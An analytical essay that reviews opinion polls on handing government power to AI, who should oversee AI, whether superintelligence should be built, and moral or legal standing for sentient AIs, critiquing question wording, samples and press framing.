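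The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also campaigns on the subject. It has signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, whose principles the poll tested, and it published the results on the declaration's website beside an invitation to endorse the declaration. On the same page, FLI calls the findings "a clear mandate for policymakers". An advocate's poll can be accurate, and FLI deserves credit for publishing the wording so that readers can check its claims. But FLI wrote both sides of the argument, and a supporter of AI autonomy would surely have written a better Statement B.

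### Support for government by AI

A poll by a sponsor with different politics points the other way. The Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, and the polling company Rasmussen Reports surveyed 1,496 likely voters aged 18 to 39 from 31 October to 2 November 2025. Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025) gives three proposals for handing power to "an advanced AI system", each with an introductory remark:

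| Power the AI would receive | Introductory remark | Support (%) | Oppose (%) | Not sure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the majority of public policy decisions, taken from most human lawmakers | Many Americans are unhappy with officials, agencies and politicians | 41 | 49 | 10 |
| Authority to determine people's rights, under a revised Constitution | Many Americans are dissatisfied with the Constitution and the Supreme Court | 36 | 56 | 9 |
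| Control of all the world's largest militaries, to reduce deaths in war | Conflicts continue around the world, including in Ukraine | 35 | 56 | 9 |

More people opposed each proposal than supported it. Still, support was notable for such radical ideas, with 20 per cent strongly supporting the proposal on public policy.

All three proposals begin with the condition "If AI continues to improve", and none mentions whether humans could take the power back. On public policy they presumably could, since some human lawmakers would remain. The proposal on rights looks much more like a permanent transfer, because those rights include ones "related to… government authority", and an AI that decides what governments may do could forbid them to dismiss it. An AI that commanded every large army would be even harder to remove. Yet support falls by only five or six points between the first row and the others.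 If respondents had cared a lot about being able to reverse the decision, support would have fallen further, so many of them probably weren't thinking about it.

The Washington Times (2025) made the policy question look more neutral than it was by quoting it without the remark about unhappiness with officials. It also described the AI as "capable of running the government more efficiently", which respondents had not been told.

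### Why the results conflict

Donald Kendal, who directs the Heartland centre behind the poll, thinks young people have lost faith in institutions. In Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (2025), he says roughly that they see institutions as so broken that putting AI in charge could hardly make things worse. He finds this alarming, and his explanation fits his think tank's concern about young people's politics.

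Although distrust of politicians is common, unhappiness with the government does not seem to be the main cause of support for AI rule. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 per cent said that neither party could be trusted to do a good job on AI, more than chose either party. But in the detailed results from Rasmussen Reports, 57 per cent of those who strongly approved of President Trump's performance supported the policy proposal, compared with only 24 per cent of those who strongly disapproved.

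Kendal could reply that many admirers of Trump despise Congress and the federal agencies, and want an AI to replace those institutions. This is partly convincing, because approval of one president is a crude measure of trust in government. But it makes the explanation much more complicated, because Kendal would then have to account for why people who distrust the president so rarely draw the same conclusion. A better test would offer people who are disillusioned with politicians an alternative other than AI, such as an assembly of randomly chosen citizens. If they liked that just as much, their answers would reflect their dislike of politicians and tell us little about their views on AI.

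Wording must account for part of the conflict. The Heartland question gives respondents a reason to take power from politicians but none to leave it with them, whereas FLI's Statement A presents human control alongside an off-switch and honest companies. Heartland's wording could also lead respondents towards caution. In a poll of 1,067 likely voters of all ages six months earlier, Rasmussen Reports' *Questions* (2025) prefaced a proposed law with the remark that the spread of AI "raises serious concerns about how AI might treat people". The law would require companies to design AI that protects constitutional rights, and 77 per cent supported it, according to Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence*.

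The gap between 77 and 41 per cent can't be used to measure the effect of the prefaces, because the May and November proposals differ too much. An AI that must protect people's rights is also quite different from one that determines what those rights are. Both prefaces favoured support but only one proposal won a majority, so a one-sided preface is not enough to win one.

The sample matters at least as much. In the Heartland poll, support for AI control of policy was 53 per cent among people aged 25 to 29 and 27 per cent among those aged 35 to 39. If under-40s make up 30 per cent of likely voters, total support would be about 12 per cent if nobody older supported the proposal, and about 31 per cent if older people supported it as often as those aged 35 to 39. Support across the whole electorate is therefore likely to be well below 41 per cent, unless it rises again after 40.

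There is probably also a real minority in favour of rule by AI. One sign is that the same groups were unusually supportive on all three Heartland questions, as we would expect if they had a consistent outlook on AI. Among strong approvers of Trump, 57, 54 and 52 per cent backed the proposals on policy, rights and the military, compared with 24, 22 and 24 per cent of strong disapprovers.

Careless answering, in which people tick the same box all the way down a page, would have the same effect. Some results are strange enough to make this a serious possibility. Among respondents who called religion very important in their daily lives, 48 per cent supported giving an AI authority to determine rights that expressly included religious practice. Among the 86 people without a high-school diploma, 70 per cent supported AI control of policy, with a margin of error of about 10 points even if they were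 a random sample. Heartland could have distinguished sincere answers from careless ones by including an opposite proposal, such as a ban on AI making policy, and counting how many people supported both.

Other polls suggest that few people firmly support giving AI the final say. Just 3 per cent would give it the final say on medical scans, and below 10 per cent would do so on loans or parole. Only 2 per cent of FLI's respondents disagreed that humans should be able to override AI. It would be odd to trust an AI with all of banking law but not with a single loan. Perhaps people compare an AI government with politicians they dislike, but imagine being turned down when they think about an AI deciding loans.

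The sample and the wording probably explain more of the conflict than distrust of politicians does, and the share of all adults committed to AI government is likely closer to a tenth than two fifths. Many others may hold both views without contradiction. FLI's Statement A says that people should decide what to delegate, and a voter who wants to delegate most public policy to an AI that Congress can dismiss could agree with both that statement and Heartland's policy proposal. To test this, a pollster would need to ask the same people about AI government twice, once with a guarantee that voters could end it and once without.

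### Which humans should have control

Most of these polls treat humans as a single party. But the "human operators" who can shut down an AI under FLI's principle might be a company's engineers, soldiers or civil servants, and people who are glad that someone can shut it down may still object strongly to who that is. FLI did ask about this, with a statement that opposed concentrating control in a few hands and said the public should guide the big decisions. Respondents preferred it by 69 per cent to 16 over a rival statement that accepted concentration in return for faster progress.

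The most detailed study of whom people would choose is *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026), by researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation. They surveyed 2,000 adults in March and April 2025, first asking how important it was that a responsible entity monitor and oversee AI systems that "rival or exceed human levels of capability". On a ten-point scale, 78 per cent answered 6 or more and 48 per cent answered 10.

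They then asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI, and offered six options in random order:

- the US government
- a foreign government
- private firms
- a public-private partnership
- a multinational partnership
- no oversight necessary

"None of the above" was the most popular single answer. More than half of those who did choose an option picked one of the two partnerships.

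Sargent and colleagues interpret "none of the above" as having no opinion, and conclude that many Americans want oversight but haven't decided who should provide it. Some respondents surely meant that, but others may have meant that they trusted none of these bodies, or that nobody should operate such systems at all. A separate "don't know" option would have distinguished these groups. The question also combines operating an AI with overseeing it. Someone could want a private firm to do the first and a government agency to do the second, much as airlines fly planes and regulators inspect them, but respondents could choose only one answer. Since an AI was not among the options, the study doesn't show how many people would have preferred one to all of the human options.

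The researchers also used a regression, which estimates how each of several characteristics is related to an answer while holding the others fixed. Each extra point on the scale for the importance of monitoring multiplied the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" by about 1.23. Someone who answered 10 had about 2.8 times the odds of an otherwise similar person who answered 5. The multiplier was about 1.12 for the US government and 0.91 for private firms. People who care most about oversight thus seem to prefer that it come from beyond their own country, although this correlation doesn't show that the concern caused the choice.

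However, Americans do not want to give up national leadership in exchange. In the RAND survey, 72 per cent rated US world leadership in AI at least 6 out of 10 in importance, and people who worried more about Chinese leadership were more likely to choose the US government or private firms. In *AI Governance*, Fathom, an American group that favours a role for independent experts in oversight, made respondents choose between international coordination on artificial general intelligence and full American control. They preferred coordination by only 49 per cent to 41.

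Polls that offer other options produce different winners. In Fathom's survey, 71 per cent trusted independent experts, 61 per cent technology companies, 51 per cent federal agencies and 37 per cent elected officials. The figures add up to 220, so people could evidently choose more than one. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 poll that allowed only one choice and did not list experts. Voters split between the technology industry (28 per cent), state governments (26) and Congress (24), with 11 per cent choosing the president. Future of Life Institute (2025) asked who should determine the development of superhuman AI. International scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations took the top three places, and technology companies came fourth.

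Experts rank well in the surveys that list them as an option, but the evidence on companies is contradictory. Fathom's 61 per cent is hard to reconcile with a Pew survey described in the University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI's Societal Impact*, in which 59 per cent had little or no confidence that American companies would develop AI responsibly. Even more, 67 per cent, had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate it. GovAI (2019) likewise found that Americans trusted technology companies more than the government to manage AI.

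People may like to combine companies and the government because they have little trust in either, and a partnership lets each watch the other. In September 2026, respondents to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) wanted the two to manage AI together, and tended to doubt that companies would manage it responsibly alone. A partnership also leaves open who prevails when the two disagree, as Quinnipiac's combination of doctor and AI did.

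## Whether superintelligence should be built at all

Many people would rather nobody built a superintelligence for anyone to control, but it is hard to tell how many, because headlines often merge four different answers:

- nobody should ever build it
- nobody should build it until it is proven safe
- companies should develop AI more slowly
- companies should develop AI as fast as possible

Only "never" is a preference for a long-run future without superintelligence. "Not until it is proven safe" sets a condition, and wanting slower development is about timing. If scientists agreed in 2050 that they knew how to build a safe superintelligence, people who had said "never" would still object. Those who had said "not until it is proven safe" would no longer have that objection, and those who had wanted slower development might feel that 2050 was slow enough.

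The first two answers can be hard to tell apart. Someone who thinks a superintelligence could never be proven safe may choose "not until it is proven safe" and mean that it should never be built. People may also accept superintelligence on that condition without wanting it.

### How many people say "never"

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) poll of autumn 2025 is especially useful here because respondents could choose between "never" and a conditional answer. The polling firm Bryson Gillette ran the poll and sorted respondents into those "not bought in" to development under current conditions, those "ambiguous" about it and those "bought in". Most of the shares below come from the firm's report and FLI's own summary, and those marked "about" were calculated by subtraction.

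| How AI should be developed | Expert-level AI (%) | Superhuman AI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 17 | 30 |
| Only once it is proven safe and controllable | 40 | 34 |
| Answers classed as ambiguous | 22 | 16 |
| Through normal business development | about 12 | about 11 |
| As quickly as possible | 5 | 5 |
| None of these | about 4 | about 4 |

The true share who would prefer a future without superhuman AI could be well above 30 per cent, because some of those who gave the conditional answer may not want it even if the condition is met. FLI did not ask them about that case.

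Many of these people still see some appeal in the technology. In the full sample, 67 per cent rated "solving all major scientific challenges" a good reason to develop superhuman AI. At least 31 per cent of the sample must therefore have given that rating and also answered either "never" or "only once it is proven safe".

The Future of Life Institute also asked people to rate several approaches to advanced AI one at a time. It reported that 73 per cent supported "slow, heavily regulated" development and 64 per cent supported an "immediate pause" until the technology is proven safe. (A separate question produced the other 64 per cent, who answered "never" or "only once it is proven safe".) At least 37 per cent must have supported both approaches, although development can't continue slowly while it is paused. Some may have wanted a pause first and slow development afterwards, and others may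 have preferred either to what companies were doing at the time. These ratings therefore don't show how many people want AI stopped and how many want it slowed.

### "95% of Americans"

The FLI press release *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes Tegmark as saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The figure is everyone in the poll except the 5 per cent who chose "as quickly as possible", so it includes people whose answers the pollster called ambiguous and the few who gave none of the listed answers. It also includes about 11 per cent who wanted superhuman AI to go ahead through normal business development, a group Bryson Gillette counted as "bought in".

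The 64 per cent of Americans who said "never" or "only once it is proven safe", a figure that the press release also gives, are a much fairer measure of opposition than Tegmark's figure. In his defence, Tegmark said "race", and someone who is happy for companies to build superhuman AI in the ordinary course of business may well not want them to race. Undecided people don't want a race either, in the sense that they have no such wish. But "don't want" usually implies opposition. By Tegmark's way of counting, 70 per cent of Americans don't want a permanent ban on superhuman AI, because only 30 per cent chose "never".

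FLI's claim that only 5 per cent support the "status quo" has a similar weakness. FLI assumes that "as quickly as possible" describes how companies develop AI today, but someone who approved of how things were going in 2025 might have thought "normal business development" described it better. Counting both answers raises support for the status quo to 16 per cent, still a small minority.

The press release accompanied a public statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, "not lifted before" there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable. Tegmark says in the release that experts want to ban superintelligence. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, says that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. Both descriptions are possible because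 people who say "never" and people who say "not until it is proven safe" agree about what to do now, and would disagree only if somebody met the conditions. The release's headline, which says that a poll shows Americans "don't want" superintelligence, does not distinguish between these two positions.

### The polls of autumn 2026

In September 2026, current and former Anthropic employees warned that AI could kill everyone, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace. Several pollsters asked Americans about AI that month, so the answers were given amid unusually alarming news.

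The research firm Public First asked 2,064 adults for Politico whether to pause or continue AI development. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives the American results. Bryson Gillette asked registered voters about companies building "superintelligent AI", which it defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that survey. The table lists these two polls alongside those of CBS News and AP-NORC.

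| Poll | Dates and sample | Question | Result (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September, 2,064 adults | Pause development or continue it? | Pause 48, continue 31, don't know 22 |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September, 2,051 adults | What should happen to AI development? | Most said slow it down, very few said stop it |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September, 2,140 adults | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | Too fast 64, about right 27, too slow 8 |
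| Bryson Gillette | End of September, 1,000 registered voters | Should companies build superintelligent AI? | Oppose 58 |

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from the same autumn, 55 per cent called a slowdown good and 13 per cent called it bad.

Nearly half of Americans wanted a pause when Public First polled them, but hardly any of those CBS News polled wanted to stop AI completely. One reason for the gap is that a pause can end. The polls also offered different options. Public First offered nothing between pausing and continuing, so people who wanted AI to develop more slowly had to pick one or the other, and many presumably picked the pause. CBS News offered "slow down", and most people chose it. They mentioned competition with China and medical benefits as reasons not to stop.

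Public First also built a reason into each option. According to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, the first was that AI is good enough now, so development should pause to reduce the risks, and the second was that development should continue because of its significant benefits. Neither option fits someone who thinks today's AI is not good enough but fears what might come next. Neither option specified how long a pause would last or what would end it, so some supporters may have imagined six months and others a permanent halt.

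News outlets then changed the result when they reported it. Digi24, a Romanian news site, writes that a majority of adults in the United States, Canada and Europe want to suspend AI development, but also that support ranged from 45 per cent in Germany to 51 per cent in Britain. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* gives the highest figure as 50.8 per cent, with a margin of error of 2.2 points, so we can't be sure that a majority in any of the six countries wanted a pause. In the United States, supporters of a pause were a majority only among people with an opinion, at about 61 per cent. The Blaze writes that 31 per cent wanted development to continue "unabated", a word that would exclude anyone who wanted it to continue under strict rules. The pause in the question was also narrower than many headlines suggest. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*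 quotes Politico's description of it as a pause in developing "more advanced AI models", which would let people keep using existing models.

AP-NORC asked only about the speed of AI development, which doesn't show whether people want superintelligence. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes one respondent, Kelly Opp of Albuquerque, who expects AI to keep progressing and says that the speed "doesn't really bother me". She also expects people to overuse AI, and thinks that it can make them lazy and weaken personal connections. People can accept the pace and still dislike where AI is heading, while someone who wants superintelligence may say that AI is developing too fast because she wants the engineers to get it right.

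Many people also wanted AI to slow down before the news of September 2026. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* describes a 2023 poll by the AI Policy Institute and YouGov in which 72 per cent of voters wanted to slow AI development and 8 per cent wanted to speed it up. In a May 2026 poll by YouGov and The Economist, 71 per cent of respondents said AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). AI improved greatly between the two polls, so if people were judging its speed, we might expect many more to object by 2026. The questions were not identical, but the similar figures suggest that many people are wary of AI in general rather than reacting to how fast it is moving.

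Pollsters can get even higher figures by making speed sound careless. The 2025 Axios Harris poll asked people to choose between getting AI right, even if that slows progress, and advancing quickly despite mistakes. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* reports that 77 per cent chose the first and 23 per cent the second. Someone enthusiastic about superintelligence could easily have chosen the first option.

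These polls are good evidence that Americans want more caution than they think companies are showing. Far more people wanted AI to develop more slowly than wanted it to develop faster, under several different wordings, including in AP-NORC's probability sample. Most opponents of a pause are probably content with roughly the present speed. Although 31 per cent told Public First that development should continue, only 8 per cent told AP-NORC that AI was developing too slowly.

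We can infer very little from these results about what people want in the long run. Suppose a slowdown would delay superintelligence from 2035 to 2045. Someone who wants it to arrive safely could support the delay, and so could someone who hopes it never arrives but considers a delay better than nothing. We can't infer people's long-run preferences from widespread fear either. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 per cent were concerned about a possible threat to human survival, but a person with that concern could reasonably give any of the first three answers.

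Bryson Gillette's poll is the only one in the table specifically about superintelligence. The 58 per cent who were opposed probably include many voters who would accept superintelligence once it was proven safe, because the poll offered no conditional answer. When the same firm offered one in 2025, slightly more people chose it than said "never". If opinion had not changed much in a year, only about half of the 58 per cent would say "never" if they had the choice. Some respondents may also have objected to *companies* building it and preferred a government or an international project. And 61 per cent predicted that humans would keep little or no control over superintelligent AI, so some opponents might change their minds if they were convinced otherwise.

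Politicians mix these answers too. After the midterm elections of November 2026, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause on advanced AI, federal regulation and a permanent ban on superintelligence. Landes points out in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that these are three separate demands, though the headline mentions only the ban. Under the bill behind them, the pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10^25 computing operations and would end once a federal review process was working. The ban would last unless Congress repealed it. A voter whose answer is "not until it is proven safe" could support the pause and the regulation but oppose the ban.

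Voters had a more direct say that November in roughly 45 local ballot measures on data centres, and they passed about 33 that restricted them. But the main worries behind those votes were electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure. Someone could vote against a nearby data centre without objecting to a company training a superintelligence somewhere else.

### Is it wrong to build it, or only dangerous?

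People who say "never" may think that creating superintelligence would be wrong however well it turned out, or that it could never be safe enough. Better safety research could answer the second objection but not the first.

Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) at the University of Wisconsin–Madison came closest to asking about this in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed 2,519 American adults online from 7 to 16 October 2025, starting two days after FLI's poll ended. People rated five moral statements on a seven-point scale. The table combines the three degrees of agreement into one figure and the three degrees of disagreement into another.

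| Statement | Agree (%) | Neither (%) | Disagree (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regardless of the potential benefits, it is wrong to create AI | 26.5 | 24.0 | 49.5 |
| Humanity should not have the power to create AI | 28.9 | 24.9 | 46.2 |
| Given the potential benefits, it would be irresponsible not to create AI | 35.6 | 30.6 | 33.8 |
| Humanity has a moral obligation to take advantage of AI | 26.7 | 29.6 | 43.8 |
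| Creating AI is a matter of right and wrong | 24.2 | 36.8 | 39.0 |

About a quarter of Americans said that creating AI is wrong whatever its benefits. Far more people in the same survey, 69.5 per cent, agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended consequences, so at least 43 per cent of the sample expected such harm without agreeing that creating AI is wrong. Similarly, 59.4 per cent said that AI would "cross boundaries that should never be crossed", but most of them did not agree that creating it is wrong.

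However, the quarter who called AI wrong did not all object in principle. The statement sets aside AI's benefits but not its risks. Someone who believes that AI will probably kill her grandchildren has good reason to agree that creating it is wrong regardless of the benefits, but she might withdraw the objection if the danger disappeared. Someone who objects in principle would still object if AI were guaranteed to be safe, and Eom and colleagues did not ask respondents to assume that it was.

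Many people also seem to have agreed with the statement only loosely. Half of those who agreed chose "somewhat agree", which is odd for a view that no benefit could outweigh, and only 7.1 per cent of the sample agreed strongly. 19.5 per cent opposed research that involves AI, so at least 7 per cent said it was wrong to create AI but did not oppose the research.

The Wisconsin survey was also about AI in general, and its introduction mentioned self-driving cars and apps that recognize faces in photographs or recommend music. In that survey, 26.5 per cent said that it was wrong to create AI, while only 17 per cent in FLI's poll said that nobody should ever develop expert-level AI. One would expect FLI's figure to be at least as high, because people who think it wrong to create even self-driving cars and music apps would presumably reject far more powerful systems too. The two samples differ,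 but the most likely explanation is that FLI's respondents could choose "only once it is proven safe" and the Wisconsin respondents could not. If so, some of the people who called AI wrong were worried about its safety and would have chosen a conditional answer.

For that reason, FLI's 30 per cent is probably a better guide to how many people object to superintelligence in principle, even though FLI did not ask about morality. These respondents rejected the option of developing it once it was confirmed to be safe and controllable. Some of them may only have doubted that anyone could be trusted to confirm this, so the share who object in principle is likely to be below 30 per cent. More than 30 per cent would probably prefer a world without superintelligence, because a person can want that without thinking it would be wrong to build it.

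## Living alongside AIs that may have rights

In polls about control and bans, AI is something for people to manage or do without. But some future AIs might have interests of their own, and people would then have to decide how to live alongside them as well as how to stay safe from them. For example, if an AI can suffer, a rule allowing humans to switch it off is partly a rule about how people may treat somebody.

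### Four levels of standing

A society could give AIs four kinds of standing:

- **moral concern:** people take the AI's interests into account when they decide how to act
- **protection from cruelty:** nobody may make it suffer needlessly
- **legal personhood:** it holds rights in its own name, such as owning property or going to court
- **political membership:** it has a share in collective decisions, for example a vote

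Societies already treat concern for a being's suffering separately from legal rights such as owning property. Most people think a dog's pain matters, and many countries punish cruelty to dogs, but dogs can't own property. Companies can, and they can also sue, although nobody thinks they feel pain.

People who believe AIs are conscious may still disagree about what standing they should have. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) describes several futures in which most people hold this belief. In the most generous one, AIs are equals who may vote, own property and in some places marry humans. In a more limited version, AIs are protected from cruelty, and people tolerate human-AI romances but find them abnormal. In another, people treat AIs like farmed animals, and only a small minority, comparable to vegan activists, care much about their welfare. In a fourth, people revere superintelligence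 as humanity's rightful successor and spend heavily on its flourishing, possibly to the detriment of humans. A survey that offered only "coexistence with conscious AIs" would group together people picturing very different futures, from equal citizenship for AIs to treatment like livestock.

*Protecting sentient artificial intelligence* (2021) cites a survey of professors at leading American law schools, in which just over 6 per cent counted any AIs as persons under the law. In a separate survey of 500 law professors from English-speaking countries, just over a third saw a reasonable legal basis for granting "standing" (the right to bring a case) to sentient AI. A professor could believe that no AIs are persons under the law and still see a basis for granting them standing, since the law might have room for a right that it doesn't yet recognise. Neither question measured whether professors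 want AIs to have personhood or standing.

### The AIMS surveys

The longest-running American survey on these questions is the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, run by the Sentience Institute, a research group. It defines sentience as the capacity to have positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering. The institute surveyed 1,232 adults in late 2021, 1,169 in spring 2023 and 1,099 in late 2024, and ran a supplementary survey on AI safety in 2023. It calls the samples nationally representative because they match the census on age, sex, region, ethnicity, education and income, but they are not probability samples because the respondents came from online panels.

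The table combines results from the two surveys of 2023.

| Statement | Agree (%) |
|---|---|
| Sentient AIs deserve to be treated with respect | 71 |
| We must not cause unnecessary suffering to language models that develop the capacity to suffer | 68 |
| Support for campaigns against the exploitation of AIs | 53 |
| Support for welfare standards that protect AIs' wellbeing | 43 |
| Support for legal rights for sentient AI | 38 |

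Support falls as the commitments become more demanding. Unlike respect, a welfare standard might make a useful product more expensive. The last row is a poor measure of support for legal personhood, because "legal rights" could mean a right not to be tortured or a right to own a house.

Survey respondents express both concern for AIs and fear of them. In AIMS, they were asked whether AI may harm them personally, people in the United States and future generations. Their answers averaged 4.5 across the first two waves, on a seven-point scale where 4 means "no opinion". Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023) report in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* that perceived threat rose significantly between 2021 and 2023, one of only nine significant changes in 93 comparisons. Concern for animal-like companion robots also rose. Belief that sentient AIs deserve respect fell,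 but not significantly.

Most respondents with an opinion also wanted to prevent sentient AI from existing. Support for a ban on developing it was 58 per cent in 2021, 62 per cent in 2023 and 66 per cent in 2024, a larger rise than chance would usually produce in random samples of this size. But opinion may have changed much less than these figures suggest, because two surveys in the same year differed by as much as the whole rise. The supplementary survey of 2023 found about 70 per cent support for a global ban, eight points more than that year's main survey, perhaps because its questions about human extinction made people more cautious.

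How the institute recruited people also mattered. In *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) put the 2024 questions to another 1,510 Americans through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies. Only 57 per cent of them supported the ban, and they expressed less fear of AI and less moral concern for it. They were more liberal, better educated and more familiar with AI than the main sample, but the measured differences explained only about 4 per cent of the gap in moral concern, so weighting on those characteristics would have left nearly all of it.

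All these percentages probably overstate firm support. The institute leaves out people who answered "no opinion". If they made up a fifth of the sample, 66 per cent support for a ban would be 53 per cent of the whole sample. Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement they read. In the supplementary survey, 71 per cent supported government regulation that slows AI development, but 37 per cent opposed it when the question was about opposing it, which adds up to 108 per cent.

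### How people imagine a world of sentient AIs

Respondents to the first two waves also imagined a future in which sentient AIs were widespread, and rated six statements about it from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("very much"). *World-Making for a Future with Sentient AI* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2025) analysed the answers of all 2,401 people.

| In this future world | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Researchers use AIs as subjects in scientific and medical studies | 3.43 |
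| People exploit AIs for their labour | 3.25 |
| It is important to reduce the percentage of unhappy AIs | 3.05 |
| The welfare of AIs is an important social issue | 2.94 |
| Advocacy for AI rights is necessary | 2.93 |
| People treat AIs cruelly | 2.79 |

The ratings of research, exploitation and cruelty are forecasts rather than preferences. The statements about unhappiness and advocacy are harder to classify, because rating something as "important" or "necessary" can involve a moral judgement. A low rating for advocacy is also ambiguous, because a person may give it either because they think AIs have no claim to rights or because they expect AIs to have rights already.

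People who expected more cruelty also tended to rate advocacy as more necessary, with a correlation of 0.60 on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Those who saw more mind in present-day AIs gave higher ratings to all six statements, which makes sense, since only something with a mind can be a victim of cruelty or benefit from an advocate. Vegans' cruelty ratings were 0.62 points lower than those of otherwise similar meat-eaters, which is surprising because one might expect people who object to how we treat animals to predict more cruelty toward AIs.

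Americans' individual ratings varied widely, with standard deviations of 1.1 to 1.25 points, so the averages near the middle of the scale don't mean that Americans agree on a moderately bad future.

### Caring about sentient AI and wanting to ban it

People can say that sentient AIs deserve respect and that nobody should create them without contradicting themselves. The ban applies before any sentient AI exists, and the duty to respect one applies if the ban fails or comes too late. In the same way, a dog lover can want to ban the breeding of dogs that struggle to breathe and still insist that people look after the ones already born.

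It is uncertain how many people hold both views. In 2023, 71 per cent agreed about respect and 62 per cent supported the ban. If everyone had expressed an opinion, at least 33 per cent would hold both views. If a fifth of the sample had no opinion on each question, the minimum would fall to about 6 per cent, though the true overlap would probably be much larger.

People may support a ban on sentient AI for the AIs' sake, because they fear that a company would run millions of copies of a suffering program before anyone noticed. They may also support it for humanity's sake, because they think sentient AIs would be dangerous, or would have moral claims that made them awkward to own and switch off. One person can have both motives. The Sentience Institute lists caution about artificial sentience among the measures that could benefit sentient AIs, which fits the first motive.

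The data suggest that support for bans comes more from fear for humans than from worry that AIs will be mistreated. In the *World-Making* study, Pauketat and colleagues averaged each person's support for bans on sentient AI, AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids. This average correlated at 0.47 with perceived threat and −0.12 with seeing a mind in current AIs, but did not correlate with expected cruelty. When the researchers held other characteristics fixed, each extra point of support on the seven-point scale went with 0.04 points more expected cruelty. Someone who strongly agreed with all three bans would expect only 0.12 points more cruelty than a similar person with no opinion. If worry about mistreatment were the main reason for supporting bans, the link would surely be stronger.

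Sympathy may still play a part. Two of the three bans concern altered humans, and a person might oppose those without thinking about AI welfare. Also, some supporters may expect terrible cruelty while others expect none because they don't believe a machine could be a victim. These groups could cancel each other out in an average.

The researchers worry that fear of AI could reduce people's concern for it. In their report on the 2023 wave, Pauketat and colleagues warn that people may come to treat sentient AIs as they now treat farmed animals, acknowledging their interests but denying them legal protection. This could happen, but more fear doesn't always mean less concern. In 2024, the institute's main sample was both more fearful of AI and more concerned for it than the Prolific sample.

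Specialists are divided about whether it would be good to delay creating AIs with subjective experience. In February and March 2025, for *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people, including philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters, about "digital minds", by which they meant computer systems with subjective experience. They asked mainly for forecasts, but also asked whether a moratorium on creating digital minds until 2040 would be good or bad. Opinions were mixed and leaned slightly towards good.

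Supporters said that a moratorium would give people time to prepare and might indirectly make AI safer. Critics thought it could delay the introduction of safety measures, and digital minds might then arrive when more was at stake. A cautious person might therefore oppose a delay if they think we would learn to treat digital minds properly only by starting while there are few of them. The slight lean deserves little weight, because Caviola and Saad recruited partly from groups that study digital minds and probably overrepresented people who think the subject is important. A moratorium that ends in 2040 is also a much smaller commitment than the ban in AIMS, which had no end date.

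### Final human control over a being that can suffer

Many people probably believe that a powerful AI can suffer and also want humans to have the final say over it. In the Future of Life Institute's 2026 poll, 83 per cent agreed that human operators should be able to shut down powerful AI promptly, and in AIMS 68 per cent said that we must not cause unnecessary suffering to language models that can suffer. If both results held for a single population, at least 37 per cent would agree with both statements, even if a fifth had no opinion about the suffering and were left out of the 68 per cent figure.

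She doesn't contradict herself, because the AIMS statement rules out only *unnecessary* suffering. But she needs to decide what counts as necessary, and the humans who benefit from an AI's work may be poor judges of that.

Shutting an AI down might be like putting it under anaesthetic if its memories survive and it can be restarted, while deleting it would be closer to killing it. The institute's principle requires only the power to shut AI down, so our respondent could demand an off-switch and still object to deletion. Understanding an AI well enough to control it may require constant monitoring, and most humans would find constant monitoring of their own thoughts unbearable. Participants in the survey by Caviola and Saad mentioned monitoring and shutdown as safety measures that could harm digital minds. They also saw ways for safety and welfare to support each other. An AI whose goals fit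 ours would need less coercion, and tools for examining what happens inside an AI might reveal distress as well as danger.

Giving an AI legal personhood would not have to end human control over it. Companies are legal persons, and courts can still dissolve them. An AI could own property or sue a cruel operator while humans kept the power to override it. Humans would lose final control only if the AI's rights included a right to keep running or to refuse an override.

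Equal votes are much harder to reconcile with control. In a country with 50 million human voters, a company could run 51 million copies of a voting AI and create a majority for repealing the shutdown law. Our respondent would have to deny AIs equal votes or protect that law from repeal by any majority they could form. Either choice would deny beings that can suffer and reason an equal say over the rules they live under. Most of us would call that oppression if they were human. Whether an AI's interests should limit what a human majority may do to it is a separate moral question.

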